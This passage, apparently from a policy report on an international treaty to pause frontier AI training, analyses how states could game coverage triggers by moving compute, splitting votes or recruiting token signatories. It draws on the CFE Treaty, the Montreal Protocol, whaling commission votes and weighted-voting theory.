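Finland's accession on 8 September 2016 brought the total to 52 states and 35.1441% of world tonnage, just over the 35% threshold (IMO, 2016). The margin was about 1.7 million gross tons in a world fleet of roughly 1.2 billion, or about nine of the largest container ships of the time. If owners had moved slightly more than that to non-party registers just before Finland joined, the total would have stayed below 35%. Owners mostly choose flags for fees, taxes and crewing rules, so the count could shift for reasons unrelated to ballast water.

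Ships are easier to count than data centres. Under the law of the sea, a ship may fly only one flag at a time, and a large merchant ship keeps the same identification number for life, even if its name, owner and flag all change. These rules should prevent a ship from being counted towards two states, although a disputed ship may still be counted towards the wrong one.

### A register of data centres

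A compute treaty could similarly give each site a permanent number and a single entry listing its location, owners, large users and chips. States would submit these entries instead of national totals, and the treaty body would apply the attribution rule itself. The 6 units in D would then appear once, whichever rule the drafters chose.

The best default is probably to count a data centre towards the state where it is located. A lease or share sale can't change a site's location, inspectors can check it, and the host state has physical possession of the site if relations break down. But a site should count as covered only if the host has agreed to stop anyone from doing frontier training there, including foreign owners and tenants. Signatories should also forbid their own companies from training frontier models abroad, even at sites that don't count towards coverage.

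This default can delay the pause. In the worked case, once A, B and C have signed, coverage is 76% and the pause doesn't start, although A could order the owner to stop and C could order the user to stop. States would accept that delay to guard against the chance that D takes over the site.

Drafters who want more protection could count a site as covered only if the host, owner and user states have all signed. This rule gives the lowest coverage in either case, 76% with C signed and 74% with D signed. But it also lets an outsider lower coverage by renting chips from signatories' companies, so a state that opposed a pause could use leases to prevent one. The territory rule avoids that problem, but a company can still get round it by building its next data centre across the border.

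## Preventing moves of compute to states outside the pause

A state can lower coverage without misreporting anything by moving compute to a state that has not signed. Once A, B and C have signed, moving just over 2 units from A to D is enough to bring coverage below the threshold. A's companies could ship chips they already run to D, or send newly made chips there instead of installing them at home. They could also keep their own chips at home and train on D's. Coverage by location would then stay at 82%, but frontier training would continue.

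### How fast compute could move

On the scale used earlier, 2 units are 400,000 H100-equivalents. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 50,000 servers would weigh about 6,500 tonnes and fill roughly 65 cargo flights. Shipping them would not delay A much, but finding enough power in Thailand would, because the chips need about 270 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the country's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Training one large model also requires fast links between the chips and engineers who can rebuild the cluster.

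None of this matters if A only wants to change the count. If the treaty counts chips by location from the time they are delivered, chips still in crates in a warehouse in D count towards D's total. A could then end a continuing pause in a few weeks by shipping chips to D, without finding any power to run them.

New buildings take longer. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. At the world's average power draw per H100-equivalent, a gigawatt can run about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 7.5 units, not counting the power needed for cooling. One such site would raise D from 10 units to 17.5.

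A can avoid the dismantling by keeping its existing chips at home and sending new ones to D. If the pause lets signatories keep buying chips, and every state's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, A receives about 4.1 units of new compute in the first month. If it sends just over half of those units to D, coverage falls below 80%. A's companies can say they chose D for its cheaper power or quicker permits.

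Sending the work abroad is quickest, since a laboratory can rent chips in D and start within days if D has any to spare. Most of D's chips are probably busy serving customers. But a pause on frontier training would let A's data centres keep serving customers, so D's customers could move their everyday work to A's chips, freeing D's chips for training.

A state outside the pause would also need skilled staff. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who relocate could help such a state a lot. The team's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid signatories' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world.

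The building times in the table are Finke's. The others are rough guesses.

| Move | Likely time | Main limits | Coverage by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips to a warehouse | Weeks | Packing, freight, customs | Falls on delivery |
| Installed chips to a working site | Weeks to months if the site is ready, otherwise 4–12 months | Power, cooling, networking, engineers | Falls on delivery |
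| New chips to a foreign site | The same, without the dismantling | Chip supply, power, buildings | Falls with each delivery |
| Training work to foreign chips | Days to weeks | Spare chips abroad, researchers | Does not change |

### A pause that leaks or a pause that anyone can end

Under a one-time trigger, the pause stays in force however much compute leaves it. Suppose A moves 5 units of compute to D, and A's companies keep training on them. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, A gets 8.9 instead of 7.4. But if A, B and C each move a tenth of their compute, the pause covers only 73.8 units, and states outside it host 26.2 instead of 18. The signatories still can't train at home, and all three do worse than if nobody had moved any compute. A gets 6.7 instead of 7.4, B gets 33.7 instead of 37.4, and C gets 40.9 instead of 45.4.

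A continuing trigger would free B and C from a pause that no longer protects them, but it would also let A end the pause whenever it liked.

A treaty could keep the pause in force but let states harmed by a move of compute withdraw individually. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) has a similar clause. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Inspections and Verification*, a party may withdraw with 150 days' notice if another party builds up weapons of the types the treaty limits, but outside the treaty's scope, on a scale that obviously threatens the balance of forces. In a compute treaty, only states that had not moved compute themselves should have this right. If A moved compute, it would then risk staying bound while B left and resumed training, which would be much worse for A than the pause ending for everyone.

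Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, shorter than the periods in most of the 86 international agreements in a dataset he cites. He imagines an outsider that used to be far behind, has just obtained enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build a site for them. If construction takes at least four months, a signatory that gives notice when it starts will be free of the treaty by the time the site opens. The reasoning fails if the outsider already has an empty building with power, or if signatories notice the construction late. Finke also assumes that signatories have no reliable way to prevent or predict an outsider's growth. With good monitoring, they could accept a longer notice period, which would make it harder for a reluctant signatory to leave.

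A state might claim a right to leave even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as such a change. But a state can't rely on a change caused by its own breach. If the treaty bans transfers, A can't ship chips to D and then cite D's new strength as its reason to leave.

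### Soviet tanks east of the Urals

The CFE Treaty is also the best-documented case of a state moving equipment that a treaty was about to limit. Sixteen NATO and six Warsaw Pact states signed it on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, but not east of the Urals, and required states to destroy or convert any excess.

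The Soviet Union's own figures for the treaty area, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, show how much left before the signing.

| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 50% |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 49% |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 55% |

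The Soviet Union moved some of the equipment east and destroyed, exported or converted some. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* puts the eastward transfers at more than 50,000 pieces. Accounts differ on how many tanks were moved. Soviet diplomats said that 8,000 had gone to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, while the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the signing, gave a figure of at least 15,000.

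The transfers were legal because the treaty had not yet been signed, and they greatly reduced the amount of equipment the Soviet Union had to destroy. American officials had predicted that it would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) put the final requirement at about 23,000. Most of the difference came from the fall in Soviet holdings before the treaty was signed. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union 46,325 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles, about 95,000 fewer than it had in July 1988 but only about 17,500 fewer than it declared in November 1990.

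The committee cites other reasons besides avoiding destruction, including unilateral Soviet cuts and agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. A data centre operator that moves abroad during negotiations could also have mixed reasons.

The moves also confused American intelligence. American officials at first thought the Soviet declaration left out 20,000 to 40,000 items. Three months later they had lowered their estimate to 2,000 to 3,000. A Congressional Budget Office memo, printed with Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, suggests that American intelligence had lost track of weapons on their way east. The transfers also left fewer sites to inspect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, the number of Soviet units open to routine inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than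 1,000.

A much smaller manoeuvre did more to delay the treaty. The Soviet Union had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to its naval infantry and equipped new coastal defence units, then argued that the treaty didn't cover naval forces. These units had 3,738 pieces of equipment, made up of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union also claimed an exemption for 1,791 armoured vehicles in its missile forces. None of the other 21 signatories accepted the naval argument. James Woolsey, the American negotiator, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept it "over my dead body". In February 1991 the United States said it would not submit the treaty to the Senate, which was enough to block it because every signatory had to ratify it.

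The two sides settled in June 1991. The naval units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union agreed to count it and to cut an equal amount elsewhere, half in the treaty area and half east of the Urals. It also declared that all armaments in the area would count, whatever force they belonged to. A compute treaty needs the same rule for chips, whoever holds them. Otherwise, a state could transfer a data centre to its defence ministry and claim that the treaty covers only civilian chips.

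The other states got only a political pledge about the equipment that had already gone east. The Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces by the end of 1995, roughly a quarter of what it had moved, and not to store the rest where it could be brought back quickly. The other states could check this only by satellite. Russia, which inherited the pledge, missed the deadline and in 1996 set a new deadline of 2000. One Russian general said the weather had already made the equipment useless.

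The treaty still contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of military equipment, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Moving the tanks also made them less useful militarily, since they ended up more than 1,500 miles from NATO's border. Chips that A moves to D stay just as useful, because A's researchers can reach them over a network. But A would be leaving them in another state's hands, whereas the Soviet Union kept its tanks on its own soil.

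### Choosing the count date before the talks end

The Heritage Foundation wanted the United States to refuse to sign unless Moscow agreed to destroy the equipment it had moved east since the talks began in March 1989. This would in effect have set the count date 20 months before the signing. The Senate committee thought the only practical alternative to accepting the transfers would have been to negotiate faster.

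The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based its trigger on past consumption. It required ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986, so moving a factory in 1988 could not change any party's share.

Suppose A moves 5 units to D during the compute talks and then signs with B and C. If the treaty counts chips by their location at signature, coverage is 77% and the pause doesn't start. If it uses their location on the day talks opened, coverage is 82% and the pause starts. The drafters should choose a date that has already passed when they announce it, because a future date would give states time to move chips.

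The treaty should use serial numbers to fix the home state of each chip that existed on an early date, and assign later chips when their makers deliver them. Fixing only national totals on that date wouldn't work, because if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips that existed a year before the count make up only 38% of the stock. Fixing the home state of each chip requires records from before the talks, which is another reason to start registering chips early.

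The date of a move also needs checking. In additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, a senator quoted testimony from the acting head of the CIA that some Soviet weapons did not reach their destinations until about a month after the signing. The senator concluded that about 18,000 undeclared pieces had still been in the treaty area. His figure is far above the revised official estimate, and he was arguing for tougher terms. But the testimony alone implies that some equipment was still in transit when the Soviet Union declared it gone. A chip in transit should count towards the state it left until inspectors confirm its arrival.

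### Transfer bans and trade limits

The most direct remedy is to ban signatories from sending AI chips to non-signatory states or building data centres in those states. The ban has to begin when a state signs, because if it began only with the pause, states could move their chips first. The CFE Treaty is a precedent for early obligations, since its signatories exchanged data when they signed, before any of them had ratified it.

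A ban works better against companies than against governments, but even companies can evade it. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China equals 3.3 units in the running example. Smuggling that much took years, but it is more than A needs to move. If A's own government wants the pause to end, it can ignore smuggling or openly break the ban.

So the treaty should also remove the reward by counting moved compute towards the state it came from for a fixed period. If A ships 5 units to D under this rule, official coverage stays at 82%. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule. It calculated a party's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties.

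Old moves matter less as compute grows, so the period need not be very long. If every state's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the margin above 80% grows from 2 units to 5.2 after one year and 13.5 after two. If the rule lasts two years, A would have to move more than a quarter of its original 50 units to end the pause when the rule expires.

The weakness is that official coverage no longer reflects where the chips are. After A's move, B and C face an outsider with 15 units, but the official count is still 10. The treaty body should therefore publish coverage both by origin, which would decide whether the pause lapses for everyone, and by location, which would decide whether B and C may withdraw. New chips that A's companies send straight to D have never been in A, so the treaty would have to credit them to the home state of the company that ordered them. Companies could evade this by having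 a local partner place the order, which only a transfer ban would help prevent.

Trade limits can make a non-signatory a less attractive place to move compute. The Montreal Protocol banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The treaty also provided for bans on some products that contained the chemicals. A non-party could be exempted if it showed that it met the treaty's standards. The MIRI team proposes similar limits for AI. Parties would withhold chips and chip-making equipment from non-parties and ban imports of AI services that non-parties develop.

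A ban on chips would have a strong effect if the main suppliers joined. The MIRI team notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Non-parties' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete. The effect would be much weaker if China stayed out, because it makes its own chips and is trying to replace the foreign parts of its supply chain.

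Import bans on AI services are harder to enforce. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for the banned chemicals, but nothing in a chatbot's answer shows which data centre produced it. The Montreal parties faced the same problem with goods that had been made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, and decided that banning those goods was not feasible. A government that wants a strategic lead might also accept losing its foreign customers. Trade limits are therefore more likely to stop a company from moving to D than to stop D from racing.

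### Export controls in December 2026

American export law already contains some of the mechanisms for a transfer ban, and more may follow. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that three bills would join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. None of the three is law yet, but one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

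The United States chooses which countries these controls cover according to its own security policy, whereas a pause treaty would need them to cover the countries that haven't signed. If China joined a pause and an American ally did not, the United States would have to start selling to China and stop selling to the ally. A government can also relax its own controls, as the United States did when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a continuing trigger, a reluctant A could end the pause by licensing one large sale to D. The treaty should therefore require controls on sales to all non-signatories and let A relax them only with the other signatories' consent.

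### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require checks that exported chips have stayed where they should be. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that location signals are only one of several permitted methods, and that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording is clear enough. An operator that has moved its chips can bring them back for an audit if it knows the date.

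A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. This suits a trigger well, because signatories mainly need proof that their chips have not left. The method is less useful near borders. For example, timing from a server in Singapore could not by itself show whether a chip was in the city or across the strait in Malaysia. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

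The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not comment.

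The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so adding location data would require little technical change. Trade associations first want proof that the system works at global scale, which the group calls a catch-22 because getting that proof requires deploying the system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips. A rival state would have the same worry about American chips that regularly contact a server abroad, so a treaty would need servers that no single government runs.

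The treaty also has to specify how to count a chip that stops reporting its location. The chip might be broken, offline for maintenance, or being shipped to D. If such chips count as outside the pause, A can end the pause by disconnecting just over 2 units' worth without moving any. If they still count as inside, A can ship them out unnoticed. A sensible rule would keep counting a chip at its last confirmed location for a few days while inspectors look for it.

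### How much time signatories have to respond

Finding a breach helps only if the other states still have time to act on it. Gan uses a model of two paused rivals to estimate when that time runs out. The follower starts six months behind. It would initially need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader in secret, but this catch-up time shrinks as its compute grows.

Gan adds a game in which both states pay for monitoring. Each state's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without an answer from the other side. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average and the victim has *w* months to respond, the cheat escapes detection in time with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

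2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*))

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*, and complying is otherwise worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will accept more than 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

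| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs two months to restart training | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both states also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower depends less on the leader's ideas and more on its own research | 8.0 |

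The last row is the closest to a transfer of compute. When the follower's own research is twice as strong but its initial speed is the same, the agreement lasts less than half as long. If A's companies send chips to D, the transfer may therefore do more harm than the change in coverage suggests.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. Deterrence in the model is also weak, because a cheat still has a 68% chance of escaping detection in time at the minimum level of monitoring. Gan assumes that a follower that passes the frozen leader wins something decisive. But in Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so a cheat might gain only a temporary lead. Gan also assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, faster than Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold, which makes the date too early if the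 other assumptions are right.

In the model, requiring notice before a restart also weakens the agreement. If the leader had to give Finke's four months' notice, it would need a catch-up time of 10.9 months, and the agreement would stop holding around month 4 instead of month 19. The treaty should let states respond to a proven breach at once and require notice only for ordinary withdrawal.

If signatories keep buying new chips, coverage stays steady as outsiders grow. But in Gan's model, growth in the follower's compute shortens the time to respond. To keep coverage steady and have more time to respond, signatories would also have to slow outsiders' purchases, which again depends on chip suppliers joining.

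### Placing compute abroad on purpose

Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese deal, would deliberately move compute abroad. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its site against the other, but each could destroy its chips before leaving. If the deal collapsed, both would lose most of the compute they had added and be left with smaller reserves, in proportions that reflected the balance of compute between them before the deal.

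The plan needs an arrangement like this because it lets compute keep growing. More compute would help with safety work while the deal held, but it would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. The plan's own team has estimated a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The plan's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's main example. If both sides believed the chips would not survive a collapse, they would gain less by cheating. But the arrangement depends on the chips being destroyed before they can be seized, and a state that thought it could capture the other's site intact would have a new reason to break the deal.

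A simple transfer ban would prohibit states from placing chips they control in host states that have not signed, and a count by location would understate the pause's coverage. Suppose every state's compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, and A and B put all their new chips in host states that have not signed. With A, B and C signed, their territory would hold 101 of the world's 260 units, or 39%. But A and B could still stop all training at the foreign sites, and counting those sites as inside the pause would raise coverage to 82%.

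The treaty could exempt such a site if every signatory approved it before any chips moved, and if inspectors had permanent access and had tested the means of disabling the chips. The host state should also have to sign. Mongolia, for example, has almost no frontier compute, but if it hosted such a site, its signature would determine whether a large part of the world's compute counted as covered.

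## Recognising signatures that add no restraint

Mongolia's signature would matter because of the chips it hosted. Most states with as little compute have no such role, yet a head-count trigger would give each of them the same weight as the United States. A token signature is one that counts as if it added restraint, though the state signing has almost no compute to pause. A sponsor (a state that recruits others to sign) could collect such signatures through aid, trade terms or diplomatic pressure.

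### What a sponsor pays and what it gets

In the running example, each of the twenty small states holds 0.4 units. Under the invented payoffs, a small state loses 0.4 by pausing and gains 0.28 from reduced danger, so a payment of 0.12 would cover its net loss. Suppose the trigger is 15 of the 24 states and A has signed early. D could start the pause by paying fourteen small states a total of 1.68, and would gain 38.9 from it, mostly at A's expense. A small state that knew it was the fifteenth signer could ask for far more, but D could pay any of the six remaining small states instead.

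A sponsor may also want the signatures so that it can claim world support. In the example, twelve small states would be half of all the states but hold less than 5% of the compute.

Recruits can also vote in the agreement's governing body. If each member has one vote, small states can outvote the large holders on how to measure compute, which estimates to accept and where to send inspectors. With 24 members and a three-quarters majority rule, seven small states with 2.8 units between them could block any decision. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits this danger by giving the United States and China vetoes.

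Signatures and most votes are public, so a sponsor can easily see whether it got what it paid for.

### Recruitment to the International Whaling Commission

The best-documented dispute over recruited members concerns the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Any state can join for a modest fee, whether or not it catches whales, and each member has one vote. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) traces how the membership changed. Three years after its founding in 1948, the Commission had ten members, all with commercial whaling interests. Membership grew rapidly from 1976 to 1982, and most of the new members were wealthy countries with no commercial whaling. They helped pass a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982.

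Membership then grew from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Developing countries, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, mostly joined Japan's side, which wanted whaling to resume. Richer newcomers, including landlocked Luxembourg, mostly joined the other side. By 2005, about 65% of the members that received foreign aid (25 countries) were voting with Japan.

In June 2006, the International Whaling Commission adopted the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration by 33 votes to 32, with one abstention, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The declaration, *Resolution 2006-1* (2006), calls the whaling moratorium "no longer necessary". Mongolia and Mali voted for it, and the vote would have been tied if either had stayed out of the Commission.

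The declaration didn't end the moratorium. That would take a three-quarters majority, according to the Government of Saint Lucia's *Sustainable Use Countries Score Major Victory at IWC*, although Dippel says two-thirds. Three-quarters of the 65 votes cast would have been 49, so Japan's side was 16 short. But 17 votes would have been enough to block a change it disliked. Protecting an existing rule therefore takes fewer recruited votes than overturning one.

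### Did Japanese aid buy the votes?

For years, environmentalists had accused Japan of buying votes. In 2000 Atherton Martin, Dominica's agriculture and fisheries minister, resigned and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. He said his country had been coerced. Japan denied buying votes. Nicaragua and other new members also denied the accusation, saying they voted on the science and the aid was unrelated. ENN's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* reports both sides.

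In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), Japanese whaling official Masayuki Komatsu said Japan gave 187 times as much aid to India, which opposed whaling, as to St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had over a billion people and St Vincent about 100,000, so St Vincent received roughly fifty times as much per person. That difference doesn't prove vote buying, because small islands tend to get more aid per person from most donors. Komatsu's own position was also disputed. An ABC report had attributed remarks about aid and votes to him, but Inter Press Service reported an internal memorandum from Japan's Fisheries Agency saying there was "no truth" to them.

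Dippel tested the accusation with the Commission's voting records for 1991–2006 and aid figures for 1982–2006. He counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. He then compared how its aid from Japan and from three anti-whaling donors, the United States, Britain and France, changed when it joined that bloc. The comparison matters because a country that had simply become poorer, or friendlier to the outside world, should have received more aid from all four.

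Instead, Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the year after a country joined the bloc and by another $9 the year after that, and stayed at the higher level. Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per person in all. For an island of 100,000 people, the extra $18 per person from Japan is $1.8 million a year, which is very little for a donor that wants the island's vote.

The result is stronger evidence that Japan rewarded votes than that it bought them. Japanese aid rose only after countries had joined the bloc, as a reward would. But aid from the anti-whaling donors had started to fall before then, so some countries may have turned to Japan to replace it. Dippel can't tell whether Japan approached them or they approached Japan. Much of the effect on Japanese aid also comes from five Caribbean islands.

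Two earlier studies also linked Japanese aid to votes, one of them using the votes of 26 developing countries in 1999–2004. Dippel objects that both covered only Japanese aid to existing members, so they could not compare Japan with other donors or detect any reward for joining. When he reran them and compared each country only with itself over time, neither result held.

Small states gave their own reasons in the declaration, which argued that whales eat large quantities of fish, making whaling a question of food security, and that banning it for emotional reasons could set a precedent for other fisheries. Antigua and Barbuda has kept proposing pro-whaling resolutions since Japan left the Commission in 2019, most recently this year. This suggests that it wasn't voting only to please a fellow member, although its government also points to its long relationship with Japan. *Whose Whales?*,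 a conservationist's essay (Gilkes, 2026), cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Antiguans and Barbudans opposed commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the latest resolution had four co-sponsors, Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, but that Grenada withdrew it on the last day of the meeting.

Anti-whaling countries also recruited members. British diplomats allegedly persuaded many countries to join the International Whaling Commission and vote against whaling, though not in exchange for aid. The moratorium owed much to new members that had no whaling to give up.

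Other sponsors may be harder to catch. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* studies American influence on votes in the UN Security Council from 1960 to 2015. It argues that major powers use their own aid where voters at home like the recipient, and work through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund where they don't. A treaty body that checked only a sponsor's aid budget would miss loans made through those bodies.

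A pause treaty shouldn't make a signature's validity depend on why a state signed. After decades of argument, nobody has settled why states signed the whaling convention. Payments can also be legitimate, since Plan A would reward middle powers for joining, and a state paid to sign still adds restraint if it then stops frontier training. The treaty body can more easily check what restraint a signature adds.

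### A nuclear ban without the nuclear states

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021, after 50 states, none of them nuclear-armed, had ratified it. It now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside it, as do NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American protection (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)). If the treaty had required its parties to hold a minimum share of the world's warheads before it took effect, it would not be in force, because their share is still zero.

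Supporters don't see this as a failure of design, because they wanted to set a norm that would make nuclear weapons less respectable and put pressure on the states that own them. Requiring those states to join first would have let them veto the norm. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that attacked the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join. It also expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. The norm may need more time, but it hasn't yet reduced the number of warheads. The UN General Assembly's president told the conference that he expects the world stockpile to grow.

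A simple head count is common in treaties of this kind. In an undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) coded 74 treaties by whether they needed only a set number of ratifications or also required particular states or groups to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the added requirement. Diallo suggests that human rights treaties mainly spread norms and so benefit from starting early, while treaties vulnerable to free riders need more protection.

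The nuclear ban's low threshold did little harm because its first 50 parties had no weapons to give up. If a pause took effect at a similarly low threshold, state A could be among the early signers and have to stop training while its rivals continued. Drafters who want a norm against dangerous AI could put it in a separate declaration that any state can join, and leave the number of signatories out of the pause's trigger.

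### Splitting a state, or its votes

When a trigger adds up signers' compute, recruiting small states doesn't inflate the count. Twelve small signers raise coverage by 4.8 percentage points, which is the share of world compute they agree to pause. Splitting a state doesn't inflate the count either. If A broke up into ten states with 5 units each, they would still hold 50 units in total, but under a head count they would supply ten signatures instead of one.

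States rarely break up to gain votes, but they can get separate seats for their parts. The Soviet Union had three seats in the UN General Assembly, one for itself and one each for its republics Ukraine and Byelorussia.

Splitting can still matter in the governing body, even if votes there are allocated by compute. When one voter divides its votes among several identities, computer scientists call it false-name manipulation. They often measure a voter's power with the Shapley–Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time, the index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter brings the total up to the required number.

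*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple case. Three voters have 2 votes each and a decision needs all 6, so each voter has a third of the power. If one voter splits into two with 1 vote each, all four voters are still needed, so the pair has half the power. But if a decision needs only 5 votes, the same split cuts that voter's power from a third to a sixth.

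Suppose A, B, C and D sit on a council where each has one vote per unit of compute and decisions need 80 of the 92 votes.

| State | Power with no split | If A splits into 25 and 25 | If B splits into 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| D | 8% | 5% | 15% |

A gains because the council needs both of A's halves to reach 80 votes, while B loses because the council can now reach that total without either of B's halves.

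If A's halves always vote together, A can block exactly the same decisions as before, so these percentages don't mean that A could win more votes. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) make this point in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, and add that splitting helps when voters can demand something for their support. For example, A's halves could each hold out for a larger allocation of chips. The treaty can remove most of that incentive by allocating benefits according to compute rather than bargaining power.

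The gain from splitting is limited. Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two can never double a voter's power on this index, and can reduce it sharply. Gafni and colleagues proved that the combined power of large voters can never exceed twice their share of the votes, however they split. The Banzhaf index, another common measure, has no such limit. It counts possible coalitions instead of the orders in which voters could join.

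Aziz and colleagues also showed that finding out whether a useful split exists is computationally hard in general. Finding out whether added voters can change someone's power, the mathematical counterpart of recruitment, is even harder, according to *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024). This difficulty won't protect a treaty with few members, because a laptop can check all of the roughly 17 million coalitions that twenty-four states can form.

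### Counting a regional bloc once

The European Union can join treaties alongside its 27 members. Without a special rule, it could add a 28th signature, although it has no territory or data centres apart from theirs. The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol prevent this by not counting a ratification by such a bloc (a "regional economic integration organisation") in addition to those of its member states.

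A share trigger needs the same clause. Suppose A, B and the small states have signed, so coverage is 78%, and B forms a bloc with ten of the small states. If both the bloc and its members declare the members' 24 units, signatories appear to hold 102 of 124 units, or 82%, and the pause starts. A register that lists each data centre once would also catch the double counting.

When a bloc signs, the treaty should count only the members that are themselves bound to pause. Otherwise the compute of a member whose parliament had refused could count towards the trigger. The Paris Agreement lets a bloc cast one vote for each member that has joined it, but only if none of those members votes separately.

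None of this stops recruitment, because the recruits are real states and have every right to sign.

### What small signers can contribute

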